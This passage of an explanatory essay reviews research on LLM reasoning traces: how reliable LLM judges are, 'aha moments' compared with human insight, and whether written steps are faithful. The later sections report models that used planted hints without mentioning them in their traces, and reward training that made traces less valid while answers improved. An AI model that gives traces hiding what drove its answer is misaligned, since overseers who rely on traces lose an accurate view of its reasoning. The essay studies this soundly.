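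If both coders marked a tenth of the sentences at random, they would both mark a given sentence with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both leave it unmarked with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so their expected agreement would be 0.82. With an observed agreement of 0.90, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa would be 1 if the coders agreed perfectly and 0 if one of them marked nothing.

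The table gives some published kappas for reasoning traces.

| Scheme and material | Coders compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Schoenfeld's episodes, SAT questions | GPT-4.1 and trained human annotators | 0.76 |
| Schoenfeld's episodes, olympiad-level problems, 7,067 sentences | GPT-5 and human annotators | 0.83 |
| Bloom's taxonomy, 1,633 steps | Two people, one of them an author | 0.89 |
| Bloom's taxonomy, same steps | Llama-3.3-70B and each of those two people | 0.92 and 0.91 |
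| Revisions in OLMo-3's traces, 60 sentences | Qwen2.5-7B and a panel of ten experts | 0.64 |
| Revisions in OLMo-3's traces, same sentences | gpt-oss-20b and the same panel | 0.71 |

The kappas for Bloom's taxonomy are the highest, but the task was easier than it looks. Both annotators worked from the judge's prompt, and one of them, an author, had trained the other. The comparison covered only the labels. One author separately checked where steps begin and end by looking through 50 samples. The high agreement shows that people and models can apply the rules consistently, but not that a step labelled "remember" involves remembering.

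Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a judge's mistakes. Adding up the SAT study's breakdown of GPT-4.1's errors shows that the judge put about 28% of the sentences under Verify, while the human annotators put only about 20% there. Most of the extra sentences were analysis or calculation. A researcher relying on this judge would overestimate verification by about two-fifths, despite a kappa of 0.76. Even that kappa may be too high, because it comes from a test portion on which GPT-4.1 labeled 80.5% of the sentences correctly. With the same kind of instructions, it labeled only 68.1% correctly across all the annotated sentences.

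### A judge that reversed the trend

A constant bias in the judge matters less if the only question is whether a behaviour became more common during training, because a judge that always overcounts by the same amount will still show a real rise. But the bias may change as the model does.

Kou and colleagues tracked revisions, sentences in which the model revises an earlier step, over OLMo-3's zero-RL training. Revisions became less common, according to their main judge, Qwen2.5-7B. To check this, they took 60 sentences, some from the base model and some from late in training. Ten annotators with PhD-level training discussed each sentence and agreed on a label without seeing any suggested answers. The researchers then weighted the results to represent the traces as a whole.

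On these sentences, the judge's revision rate fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, while the rate based on the experts' labels rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. The judge had labeled many sentences in the base model's traces as revisions that the experts had not. Its kappa of 0.64 would still count as "substantial" agreement by a common rule of thumb. The other judge, gpt-oss-20b, had a only slightly higher kappa of 0.71, but its revision rate changed in the same direction as the experts', rising from 1.5% to 12.9%.

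Some arithmetic shows how this can happen. The rate a judge reports combines the revisions it correctly detects with the other sentences it flags by mistake. Suppose it detects 70% of real revisions throughout training. In the base model's traces it also wrongly flags 25% of the other sentences, but late in training it wrongly flags only 2% of them. With the experts' rates as the truth, the judge would report:

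- base model: 0.70 × 1.3% + 0.25 × 98.7% ≈ 26%
- late in training: 0.70 × 15.9% + 0.02 × 84.1% ≈ 13%

These error rates are invented, but they reproduce the published reversal almost exactly. If the judge had wrongly flagged 10% of the other sentences at both stages, it would have reported a rise from about 11% to about 20%, which is the right trend even though both numbers are wrong. A single kappa for the whole sample can't show which of these situations occurred, because it pools the errors from both stages.

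Changes in a model's style could easily affect a judge in this way. During the same training run, sentences that opened with "wait" shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, and the comma after "wait" often disappeared. A judge that relies partly on these surface features would make different mistakes early and late in training, even if the model revised its work at the same rate throughout. Kou and colleagues don't establish which features misled Qwen2.5-7B.

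The experts' late rate of 15.9% has a 95% interval of 4.4% to 36.0%, so it is very uncertain how much more often the trained model revises. The experts also settled their labels through discussion, so there is no record of how often they would have agreed independently. The evidence is still strong enough to discredit the decline the judge reported.

The same judge did worse in two other comparisons with expert labels, so good performance on one kind of passage doesn't guarantee good performance on another. In one comparison, its kappa was 0.19, but revisions were rare in that sample, which pushes kappa down. A measure less sensitive to rarity gave 0.79. The other comparison used passages that the model wrote after the researchers had inserted a word into its trace. Revisions were common there, so rarity can't explain the judge's low kappa of 0.30. It detected only 26.8% of the revisions.

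Fixed rules aren't necessarily more reliable than an LLM judge. Kou and colleagues also wrote a program to detect when the model restated a quantity with a different value. Another language model reviewed 50 of the changes the program had flagged and confirmed only five. The researchers moved their results on revision rates out of the main text, following a rule they had set before the expert check, and based their main claims on direct measurements of the word "wait".

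### What coding can establish

Careful coding can support the first premise of the claim about reinforcement learning, that the trace shows the behaviour. It can also show when the behaviour occurs, which matters because a strategy is something a solver uses selectively. In the larger Schoenfeld study, Qwen3-32B in reasoning mode used 10.5% of its tokens for verification on olympiad-level problems but 55.9% on grade-school word problems. R1's share hardly changed, at 10.2% and 8.2%. Qwen3's pattern looks more like a habit of checking than a response to difficulty, though easy problems need little calculation, so even a modest check can take up a large share of a short trace.

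Coding can't establish the second premise, that the behaviour affects the answer. Zoumpoulidi and colleagues tried to predict whether answers were correct from the Bloom levels in each trace, the transitions between them and the trace's length. Traces that moved from applying a method to evaluating the result were more likely to end correctly. Predictions from length alone had a 61% chance of ranking a correct trace above an incorrect one, where guessing would give 50%. Adding the levels and transitions raised this only modestly, to 68%. Even a much stronger association wouldn't show that evaluating the result helps, because a model may be more likely to write a tidy check when it has already solved the problem.

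Coding a trained model's traces also does not establish the third premise, that reinforcement learning produced the behaviour. That requires comparing them with traces from before training, and Kou and colleagues' judge got this comparison wrong.

Categories borrowed from psychology are not enough to establish the fourth premise, that the behaviour is humanlike. Schoenfeld's scheme requires a label for every sentence, so even a trace quite unlike human reasoning would be coded as a sequence of reading, planning and verifying. Researchers have to code people's transcripts with the same scheme and compare them with the models' traces, as Priyanka Kargupta and colleagues did with a taxonomy of 28 elements.

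## Insight in people and "aha moments" in models

A coding scheme can identify the sentence where a model changes course, but calling it an aha moment implies more than a change of course. In psychology, "aha" is the feeling that often accompanies insight, a sudden change in how someone represents a problem that helps them solve it. Psychologists have tried to detect these changes without relying on what people exclaim, and their methods are a useful guide to the evidence needed to make the same claim about a model.

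### Seeing the problem differently

In one puzzle, two diagonally opposite corners are cut off a chessboard, and people must decide whether 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, can cover the remaining 62 squares. Most people start by trying arrangements, but there are far too many to try them all. They can solve the puzzle by thinking about colour instead. Every domino covers one black square and one white one, but the missing corners were the same colour, so no arrangement can cover the 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other that remain.

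Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon studied this puzzle, the mutilated checkerboard, in *In Search of Insight* (1990). They added a step to the theory of search that Simon had developed with Newell. *Leveraging Speech to Identify Signatures of Insight and Transfer in Problem Solving* (2026) summarises this step as a switch from searching within one representation of the problem to searching within another. Kaplan and Simon found that people solved the puzzle sooner if the board drew attention to the pairing without changing the possible moves, for example with "bread" and "butter" printed on alternate squares.

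Stellan Ohlsson's theory of representational change describes how the switch might happen. The solver's prior knowledge suggests an unhelpful representation of the problem, the solver gets stuck searching within it, and restructuring the representation ends the impasse. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (2025), which tests models on Japanese children's riddles, names two kinds of restructuring: relaxing a constraint and breaking up a chunk. Matchstick puzzles illustrate both kinds. The solver has to make a false equation in Roman numerals true by moving one stick. To solve III = III + III, the solver has to relax the constraint that only the numbers can change, and turn the upright of the plus sign to get III = III = III. To solve XI = III + III, the solver has to see the X as two sticks, one of which can move to make a V.

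A restructuring of this kind also gives the factors missing from R1-Zero's printed trace. The equation in that trace, x⁴ − 2ax² − x + (a² − a) = 0, is fourth degree in x but quadratic in a, so treating a as the unknown makes it easier to factor. That step would have been a good candidate for an insight.

### Measuring suddenness

Someone searching for a solution step by step should be able to feel it getting closer. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, used this idea to test for insight without asking people whether they had experienced it. In their second experiment, students worked on classic insight problems and school algebra, marking how near the solution felt every 15 seconds on a line from "cold" to "hot". Their ratings rose gradually over the last minute before a correct answer in algebra, but barely rose until the answer came in insight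 problems. The students could also predict fairly well which algebra problems they would solve, but their predictions for insight problems were no better than chance.

Warmth tended to rise more gradually for algebra than for insight problems, but there was plenty of overlap. The average correlation between the type of problem and how gradually warmth rose was 0.35, where 1 would mean that warmth always rose more gradually for algebra. Metcalfe and Wiebe admitted that they had no firm criterion for choosing insight problems and had mostly followed other researchers' labels. They proposed using the warmth pattern as the definition. But in at least one later experiment, warmth did not differ between the solutions people said had come by insight and the rest.

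In an earlier study by Metcalfe, warmth on insight problems rose more gradually before wrong answers than before right ones, so a steady sense of progress tended to predict a wrong answer.

### Is insight a separate process?

Robert Weisberg and Joseph Alba argued in 1981 that there was no evidence for insight, because people given the clue that supposedly unlocks a problem did not always solve it. Robert Sternberg and Janet Davidson replied that solving a problem can take more work after the insight, which is why Metcalfe and Wiebe chose problems that needed little work beyond it.

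Kaplan and Simon accept that insight occurs but explain it as a kind of search, in which people look for a new representation of the problem. In 1993, Schooler, Ohlsson and Brooks argued that insight is more distinctive than this because it involves processes people can't report. If they are right, a think-aloud transcript can miss the change that solved the problem.

The feeling of insight and the restructuring of a problem can occur separately. *When the Solution Is on the Doorstep* (2019) reports that chess experts did better on the mutilated checkerboard problem but had weaker aha experiences, and notes that little evidence links the feeling to restructuring. However, Laukkonen, Schooler and Tangen (2018) found that people's answers were more often correct when they came with an aha experience, especially a strong one. By then, at least six studies had produced the same basic result.

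A model can print "aha", but researchers have no independent measure of any feeling that might accompany it. They can look for a sudden change of approach and check whether the change helps.

### A formal definition for models

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro, in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, defined an aha moment so that a program could search for it in checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. They first defined a shift: the trace contains an explicit sign of reconsideration, such as "wait", and the plan then really changes. For a given problem, let Pₖ(correct) be the chance that a trace from checkpoint k is correct, and Pₖ(shift) the chance that it contains a shift. An aha moment occurs at checkpoint k if three conditions hold:

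1. **Prior failure:** Pᵢ(correct) < δ₁ for every earlier checkpoint i. Until now, the model has almost always failed on this problem.
2. **Prior stability:** Pᵢ(shift) < δ₂ for every earlier checkpoint i. Until now, it has rarely changed approach on this problem.
3. **Performance gain:** Pₖ(correct | shift) − Pₖ(correct) > δ₃. At checkpoint k, traces with a shift are correct more often than traces in general.

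The researcher chooses the three thresholds δ₁, δ₂ and δ₃. Suppose δ₁ and δ₂ are 0.25, δ₃ is 0.125, and a model writes eight traces on an invented problem at each of four checkpoints.

| Checkpoint | Correct | With a shift | Correct among those with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – |
| 2 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 8 | – |
| 3 | 1 of 8 | 1 of 8 | 0 of 1 |
| 4 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 3 of 4 |

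Checkpoint 4 qualifies because accuracy and the shift rate never exceeded 1/8 (0.125) before it, and the gain is 3/4 − 4/8 = 0.25. The full procedure also includes a statistical test, which this example omits. If the model had solved the problem twice at checkpoint 2, its accuracy there would have been 0.25, which isn't below the threshold, and no later checkpoint could have qualified.

The third condition can exclude what looks like the strongest possible aha moment. If all eight traces at checkpoint 4 had changed approach and been correct, the shifted traces would be the whole set, so the gain would be 1 − 1 = 0 and the case would not meet the definition.

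At the other extreme, a single trace can be enough. In one real case, the problem was to find the minimum of 1/a + 1/b + 4/c + 16/d for positive numbers that add up to 1. Late in training, one of eight traces reached an infinite value, rejected it, switched to a standard inequality and correctly answered 64. The other seven were wrong, so the gain from that trace's accuracy over the average for all eight was 1 − 1/8, or 87.5 percentage points. The change was abrupt and useful, as the popular claim describes, but one success in eight attempts could also be luck.

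### A million traces

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 separately on cryptic crosswords, mathematics and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of the way. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on mathematics. All the training used GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero. At regular checkpoints, each model generated eight traces per problem at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how random the sampling is), for a total of more than a million traces. GPT-4o judged whether the plan really changed in traces that contained a reconsideration phrase.

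Shifts occurred in 6.31% of the traces and did not become more common with training. Formal aha moments were rarer. According to the conference poster for *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, they occurred in 0.45% to 2.80% of problem-checkpoint pairs for the small Qwen model at the highest temperature, depending on the thresholds.

Across the three tasks, the small model was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without. This difference is weak evidence about the effect of shifts, because more than four-fifths of them came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solved whether it changed approach or not.

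Mathematics gives a fairer test. Accuracy was 14.4% in traces with a shift and 32.7% in traces without one, but this gap could arise even if shifts made no difference. For example, a model might solve an easy problem 60% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whether or not it changes approach. In 1,000 traces on each problem, it might change approach 10 times on the easy one and 90 times on the hard one. Of the 100 traces with a shift, 6 + 9 = 15 would be correct, or 15%. Of the 1,900 without, 594 + 91 = 685 would be correct, or 36%. Accuracy is lower in traces with a shift only because most of them come from the hard problem.

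When d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces on the same problem, the gap fell to about 8 points. Shifts are more common on hard problems, which explains more than half of the original gap. The size of the remaining gap is uncertain. In separate analyses by temperature, it was about 6 points at the highest setting and roughly one point or less at the other three, but its direction was the same at all four.

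The remaining gap doesn't show that changing approach does harm. Two traces on the same problem can differ before any shift occurs, and a shift may be more likely in a trace that has already gone wrong. A causal test would have to take a trace at the point of the shift and compare the outcomes with and without the shift.

On crosswords, by contrast, accuracy was higher after a shift (20.1%) than without one (9.6%), but the difference was not statistically reliable when traces were compared within the same clue. In another of the paper's analyses, on the same number of traces, shifted traces did worse. The crossword prompt also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a check failed, so these shifts were hardly spontaneous.

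### Forcing a second look

D'Aliberti and Ribeiro also had models answer each problem again after adding "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." For the small Qwen model, accuracy in mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. The second pass corrected 50,574 wrong answers and made 23,500 right ones wrong. It helped most where the model had been least certain of its next words on the first pass.

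This is better evidence than the comparison of spontaneous shifts because the researchers decided when the model reconsidered. It shows that asking a model to reconsider can help even if its own shifts usually accompany failure. But every cue asked the model to reconsider, so without a neutral second pass for comparison, the benefit might have come just from working on the problem again. The effect also varied by model, with the larger Qwen model gaining about 6 points and Llama losing about 4.

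### How far the negative result reaches

The study is good evidence that GRPO training doesn't always lead to useful aha moments, but it is weaker evidence about R1-Zero. The models it tested were much smaller than R1-Zero and had already learned to follow instructions. Training improved their scores by only 4 to 8 points in mathematics, 2 in crosswords and almost nothing in Rush Hour, while R1-Zero gained more than 50 points on the AIME. If reinforcement learning barely improved these models, it may also have had little chance to make their changes of approach more useful.

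The mathematics prompt also told models to use no more than 750 tokens, which leaves little room to make a mistake, notice it and start again. When D'Aliberti and Ribeiro ran DeepSeek-R1 under matched conditions, its traces without a shift were right only 54% of the time on a set of problems where DeepSeek had reported 97.3%, so R1 was performing far below its usual level, whatever the reason. The study also gives two incompatible figures for how often R1 changed approach on these problems, at most 0.25% in the main text and about 5% in the appendix.

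The detector misses any change of approach that comes without a phrase such as "wait" or "actually", so it would not count a model that simply began to treat *a* as the unknown. D'Aliberti and Ribeiro acknowledge this and describe their rates as conservative.

The definition also differs from human insight in a more basic way. Human insight happens within one attempt, when a person who is stuck sees the problem differently, but the first two conditions concern earlier checkpoints, whose failures the current model has no record of. Similarly, if a student fails a problem in September, takes a term of lessons, and solves it in December after changing method halfway through, the lessons may explain the success better than insight does. A model that regularly got stuck on a problem, restructured it and solved it throughout training would never qualify, because it would violate both conditions.

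These results concern a different moment from the one Laukkonen and colleagues measured. A person's aha comes with the solution, whereas "wait" usually comes with the discovery of a problem. Comparing the two therefore doesn't show that an aha predicts success in people and failure in models. The closer human comparison would be the moment someone says "no, that can't be right", and there is no reason to expect that to predict success.

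### When changing approach pays

Whether a shift helps should depend on what the model shifts to. *Know Thy Reasoner* (2026) works this out for a model that has two attempts at a problem. Let πᵢ be the chance that it starts with approach i, θᵢ the chance that an attempt using this approach succeeds, and mᵢ the average chance of success for the other approaches. Switching after a failure beats trying the same approach again if

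Σ πᵢ(1 − θᵢ)(mᵢ − θᵢ) > 0.

Each term multiplies how often the model tries an approach and fails by how much better the alternatives are. Suppose the model starts with a poor approach 70% of the time (θ = 0.2) and a good one 30% of the time (θ = 0.6). The sum is 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.176, so switching raises the chance of success by 17.6 percentage points. If the model starts with the good approach 90% of the time, the sum is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = −0.112, so switching lowers the chance by 11.2 percentage points.

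The same habit can help one model and hurt another, or help on only one kind of problem. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) found that backtracking lowered accuracy on factual questions but raised it on arithmetic with altered rules. Averaging over all shifts can hide both effects.

*The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) examined 6,000 traces by Qwen3-8B on AIME problems, without tight length limits. It distinguished isolated repairs from bursts, in which the model abandons one line of reasoning after another late in the trace. Wrong traces contained more revision and more bursts, as they did in 11 other pairings of model and problem set. Here too, being stuck may cause the bursts. Still, the result suggests that the negative association d'Aliberti and Ribeiro found isn't limited to small models with short traces.

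### Looking inside the model

In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) looked for internal signs of these moments by comparing four models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's output ("aha" models) with instruction-following models of the same sizes ("no-aha" models). The comparison does not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the "aha" models learned by imitating R1, whose conversational style DeepSeek had partly designed.

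Yang and colleagues' main measure compares how likely a model is to begin its next sentence with humanlike openings, such as "Wait" and "Hmm", and with plainer ones, such as "First" and "Calculate". They add up the probabilities of each kind and take the logarithm of the ratio of humanlike to plainer. Equal totals give zero, and totals of 30% and 10% give ln 3, or about 1.1. The average rose in both groups as puzzles became harder, but only the "aha" models passed zero. Part of the difference between the groups comes from how Yang and colleagues chose the words, which they took from those that distinguished the two groups' writing. That choice doesn't explain the rise with difficulty, but the rise is a change in wording and need not involve a new approach.

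Yang and colleagues also report that the "aha" models separate easy from hard puzzles in their early layers (layers are the successive stages of computation inside a model) and do so less clearly in later ones. They measured this with silhouette scores, which run from −1 to 1 and are near 0 when groups overlap. The scores they quote all lie between −0.045 and 0.0103, so the easy and hard puzzles were hardly separated even in the early layers.

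This analysis does not identify a moment when the model's representation of a problem changes. *ROM* (2026) finds a localised signal in Qwen3-8B's internal states, but the signal marks where the first correct solution ends, not where the model discovers it.

### Better evidence for useful changes

The most favourable recent results come from *AhaPro* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models, including Kimi K3 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on 400 picture-and-word puzzles called rebuses. In a simple rebus, "stand" printed above "I" means "I understand". The solver has to treat the position of the words as part of the meaning, so rebuses are closer to insight problems than most mathematics questions.

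These researchers compared the first and last answers within each trace. Both answers are to the same puzzle, so puzzle difficulty can't create a misleading gap like the one in the mathematics results. In all eleven models, the last answers were more accurate than the first. Qwen 3.8 Max improved most among the models with long visible traces, from 50.0% to 58.4%. It corrected 22.8% of its wrong first answers and abandoned 5.9% of its right ones.

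They also scored each stage of a trace on whether the preferred answer was right, whether the model had found the necessary clues, and whether the clues supported the answer. An aha moment counted as successful only if it raised the total score and the model kept the better interpretation in its later reasoning. Depending on the model, between 7.7% and 60.2% of the better interpretations were later dropped. Models also made no effective revision in 32.7% to 66.9% of the traces where they explicitly detected a conflict.

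Guo, Qin and colleagues produced something resembling an impasse in two Qwen models. They stopped the models' reasoning traces at a wrong answer and let the models continue, either with their earlier reasoning or with only the puzzle and a neutral statement of the evidence and the conflict. Qwen 3.8 Max kept its wrong answer in 47.7% of cases with its earlier reasoning and in 9.1% without it. Removing the earlier reasoning only slightly increased how often it reached the right answer, from 11.4% of cases to 15.9%.

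This is decent evidence that current models sometimes change interpretation midway and that doing so improves their answers. It doesn't show that the changes are sudden, like the rise in Metcalfe and Wiebe's warmth ratings, since a gradual accumulation of clues could also produce a better final answer. The researchers also didn't compare models before and after reinforcement learning.

Models can also make useful reversals without writing any words. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studies a model that, like the one that moved from "jars" to "glow sticks", answers multiple-choice questions after repeated internal computation. In 32% of cases, it favoured one answer for at least three steps in a row, then settled on another. Accuracy was 34% higher in these cases than in the rest. In 72% of reversals, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar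 in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. Moving from a superficially attractive answer to a better one is closer to Ohlsson's idea of restructuring than most instances of "wait".

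## Whether the written steps do the work they describe

A model may write "let me check this" without the words affecting its answer, just as it may change its answer without writing anything. To study this, it helps to separate three properties of a reasoning trace. A trace is useful if writing it makes a correct answer more likely, valid if each step follows from the question and the earlier steps, and faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

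A proof can be valid but unfaithful, as when a student guesses an answer and then copies a correct proof above it. *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which models relied on hints that researchers had planted in the question but didn't mention them in their traces. Those traces left out a cause of the answer, much as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment left out the position of the stockings when they explained their choices.

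### The case against reading traces as thought

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, argue from three premises:

1. **The reward doesn't grade the trace.** It depends on the final answer, so nothing requires the steps before it to be sound.
2. **Invalid traces can accompany correct answers.** A correct answer is therefore no guarantee that the steps lead to it.
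3. **"Aha" marks no inner change.** A person who says "aha" has just had a change of mind. A model has no comparable state, on this view, and its next computation differs from the last only because there is one more token to read.

They conclude that people shouldn't read a trace as thought or use it to decide whether to trust an answer. In an experiment by the same research group, people who saw a trace or a summary of it were more likely to accept the model's answer, even when it was wrong.

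The argument is narrower than the title suggests. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that traces improve accuracy, and they don't object to research on how the tokens help the model. They say their main question is whether the steps lead logically to the solution, not whether traces show "human-like reasoning", which they consider hard to define. These questions are separate, because a search algorithm's log can be valid without resembling anything a person would write, and a student's rough working can include a bad step. The argument is therefore relevant to whether written checks actually check anything, and much less to whether they resemble what people do.

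R1-Zero and most published training recipes reward correct answers without grading the reasoning steps. That reward still favours any step that makes a correct answer more likely, such as catching a mistake. The absence of grading therefore doesn't tell us whether the written reasoning is sound, and we have to examine it to find out.

### Correct answers after invalid traces

Traces in ordinary English are hard to check mechanically, so researchers have turned to artificial tasks. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The traces were logs of A*, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly explores the square with the lowest sum of distance travelled and estimated distance remaining. A program can replay such a log and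 find any illegal operation, such as entering a wall.

The researchers trained another model on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the trace from a different maze. They trained a third model without traces. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues made the same comparison with synthetic word problems in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026). In a typical problem, the model is given the number of manatees in each salt marsh and the number of organs of each kind in a manatee, and must find the number of organs in the marsh. The training problems required up to 15 operations, and the hardest test problems required 23.

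The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Traces in training | Mazes like the training ones | Cave-like mazes | Word problems, up to 15 operations | Word problems, 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 58.0 |
| From other problems | 83.3 | 11.7 | 81.7 | 17.4 |
| None | 10.0 | 0.1 | 87.6 | 17.7 |

The models trained on other problems' traces never produced a valid trace with a correct answer. In the mazes, training on these irrelevant traces worked as well as training on correct ones, and far better than training without traces. One possible reason is that writing anything gives a model more computation before it answers. A July 2026 Quanta Magazine essay, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, describes earlier work in which strings of dots could replace a readable trace. Valmeekam and colleagues think consistency matters. When they mixed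 correct and irrelevant traces in the training data, accuracy fell, then recovered as irrelevant traces came to make up most of the mix.

The results on word problems support the opposite conclusion. On problems of the length seen in training, the model with irrelevant traces did slightly worse than the model with none, and the 81.7% came mostly from short problems that the model could solve without any working. On the longest problems, correct traces raised accuracy to 58%, while the other two models did little better than the roughly 15% that a model would score by always answering zero. The content of the traces therefore made a difference of about 40 points on the hardest problems.

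Kambhampati's hypothesis, as he explained it to Quanta Magazine, is that a model retrieves an approximate answer from its training, and that the trace helps the way mumbling to yourself can jog your memory. If so, the exact words hardly matter, though related ones may help. This fits the maze results well but the long word problems less well, because the right words mattered a great deal there.

A trace can also be useful without being a valid derivation. Puduppully and colleagues scrambled the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace, which left the right names and numbers in a meaningless order. The model trained on these traces never wrote a valid one, but it solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, compared with 24.7% for the model without traces. The scrambled text still contained information about the problem, and the remaining sentences were intact.

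Even the model trained only on correct traces sometimes gave a right answer after an invalid trace. This happened in 0.5% of its correct answers at 15 operations and 31.6% at 23 operations. The second figure may partly reflect how strict the checker is. In one problem, the number of manatees in a marsh and the number of salivary glands in a manatee are both 21. A step that uses the wrong 21 still gets the right total, but the checker rejects it. Nearly half of the invalid traces at 23 operations couldn't be parsed. The figure measures how often the written derivation was defective, and Puduppully and colleagues note that a defective trace doesn't rule out useful reasoning inside the model.

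Valmeekam and colleagues then tested the premise about the reward directly by training their maze models further with GRPO, and found that rewarding answers can make traces less valid but doesn't always. In a model that had learned from correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Another model, trained on mazes without loops, improved from 79.9% to 89.6%, and its traces stayed about 98% valid.

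These models never learned English or how people write about their mistakes, so the results show what is possible but don't establish what happens in a large reasoning model. The researchers Quanta Magazine interviewed agreed that negative findings on smaller models may not hold for the newest ones. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismissed some well-known critical results as products of a quirk in obsolete models. Outsiders can't easily settle the question because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw traces.

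### Checking an answer that is already right

For large models, researchers can at least check whether reflection changes the answer. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every place where a trace reached a possible answer, and human reviewers accepted 94% of a sample of these marks. Kang and colleagues counted the text between one possible answer and the next as a reflection.

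More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but improved accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easier problems, whereas we would expect a solver to reflect where it is needed.

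Counting corrections may understate how useful reflection is, for two reasons. First, a model might correct a wrong answer once and then confirm the new answer nine times. Only one in ten of its reflections is a correction, but that one determined the final answer. Second, a model that is usually right has few mistakes to correct. If its first answer is right on 85 problems out of 100 and its final answer on 88, it gains only three points but has fixed a fifth of its mistakes.

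The definition also leaves out everything before the first answer. If a model corrects a sign error halfway through a calculation and then reaches the right answer, the correction doesn't count as reflection. Kang and colleagues' results are strong evidence that much of the checking at the end of a trace is redundant, but they don't measure how often models correct errors before the first answer.

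A second experiment in the same paper shows how checking and accuracy can rise together even if the checks correct very little. The researchers fine-tuned two models on solved problems, cutting the example traces off after the first possible answer in one dataset and after the sixth in another. Both datasets had the same number of tokens. Models trained on the longer traces scored about 4 points higher, but 3.75 points came from better first answers and only 0.3 from later reflection. Training on more checks had mostly taught the models to solve the problem the first time. The models learned by imitation rather than reinforcement learning, but the result shows that counting reflections can give the wrong explanation for an improvement.

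### Altering a step

Deleting or altering a step tests more directly whether it matters. The two traces being compared are otherwise identical, so problem difficulty can't explain a difference between them, whereas it could when d'Aliberti and Ribeiro compared traces with and without a change of approach.

Zhao and colleagues slightly changed the numbers in a step, stopped the trace right after it, added the words "The final result is", and measured the probability that the model would give its original answer. They did this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps changed. The second test matters because a correct check may seem unnecessary when the earlier steps are right, but prevent a wrong answer when one of them contains an error.

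Let E₁ be the change in probability from altering the step when the earlier steps are intact, and E₂ the change when they are altered. Their True-Thinking Score is the average size of the two effects:

TTS = ½(|E₁| + |E₂|)

Suppose that in an intact trace, the model gives its answer with probability 0.98 if a check is left alone and 0.96 if it is altered. With errors in the earlier steps, these probabilities are 0.60 and 0.10. The score averages the two effects, ½(0.02 + 0.50) = 0.26, so the check matters even though the model could have given its answer without it in the intact trace. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if both effects are near zero.

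On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and just under 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the low-scoring steps were calculations, but some were checks. In one example, after the researchers corrupted the earlier numbers, a model verified its work correctly but then still gave the wrong answer.

Zhao and colleagues also removed many steps at once. Nemotron3-Super-120B kept most of its accuracy on MATH after losing the lowest-scoring half of its steps, whereas removing high-scoring steps quickly lowered it. This makes it less likely that the low-scoring steps only look idle because other steps duplicate them, so that removing any one changes nothing.

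A more serious limitation is that the model has to answer right after the step, so the score can't include the effect of anything the step would have led it to write next. For example, "Let me substitute each root back into the original equation" may not change an immediate answer but may still lead the model to reject a false root later. Changing numbers also tests calculations better than it tests changes of plan, which may contain no numbers. The score therefore probably misses some of what reflective sentences do.

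Zhao and colleagues also changed how models used a step without changing its text. They calculated the average difference between a model's internal activity on high-scoring steps and on low-scoring steps. Adding this difference to the activity on a check that the model had not been using could make the model use the check and correct its earlier error. Whether a model uses a written step can therefore depend on its internal activity, so a reader can't tell from the text alone.

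### Letting the model continue

Resampling can capture a sentence's delayed effects, which don't show up when the model has to answer immediately. Researchers have the model continue a trace many times from just before the sentence and many times from just after it. If 40 of 100 continuations are correct without the sentence and 85 of 100 are correct with it, the sentence has raised the chance of success by 45 percentage points, including any effect through later steps.

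In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) used sentence-by-sentence tests of this sort and concluded that a few sentences in a trace have an outsized influence on the answer. They also proposed a measure that takes less computation, which scores a sentence by how much attention it receives from sentences several steps later. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when computing the next one. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of how to stop competitors from training models on copied traces, applied this measure to a small model fine-tuned on R1's output. Many of the high-scoring sentences were plans or self-checks.

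Heavy attention to reflective sentences is evidence that the model uses them, but it is weaker evidence than a resampling result because it doesn't prove that the answer would change without them.

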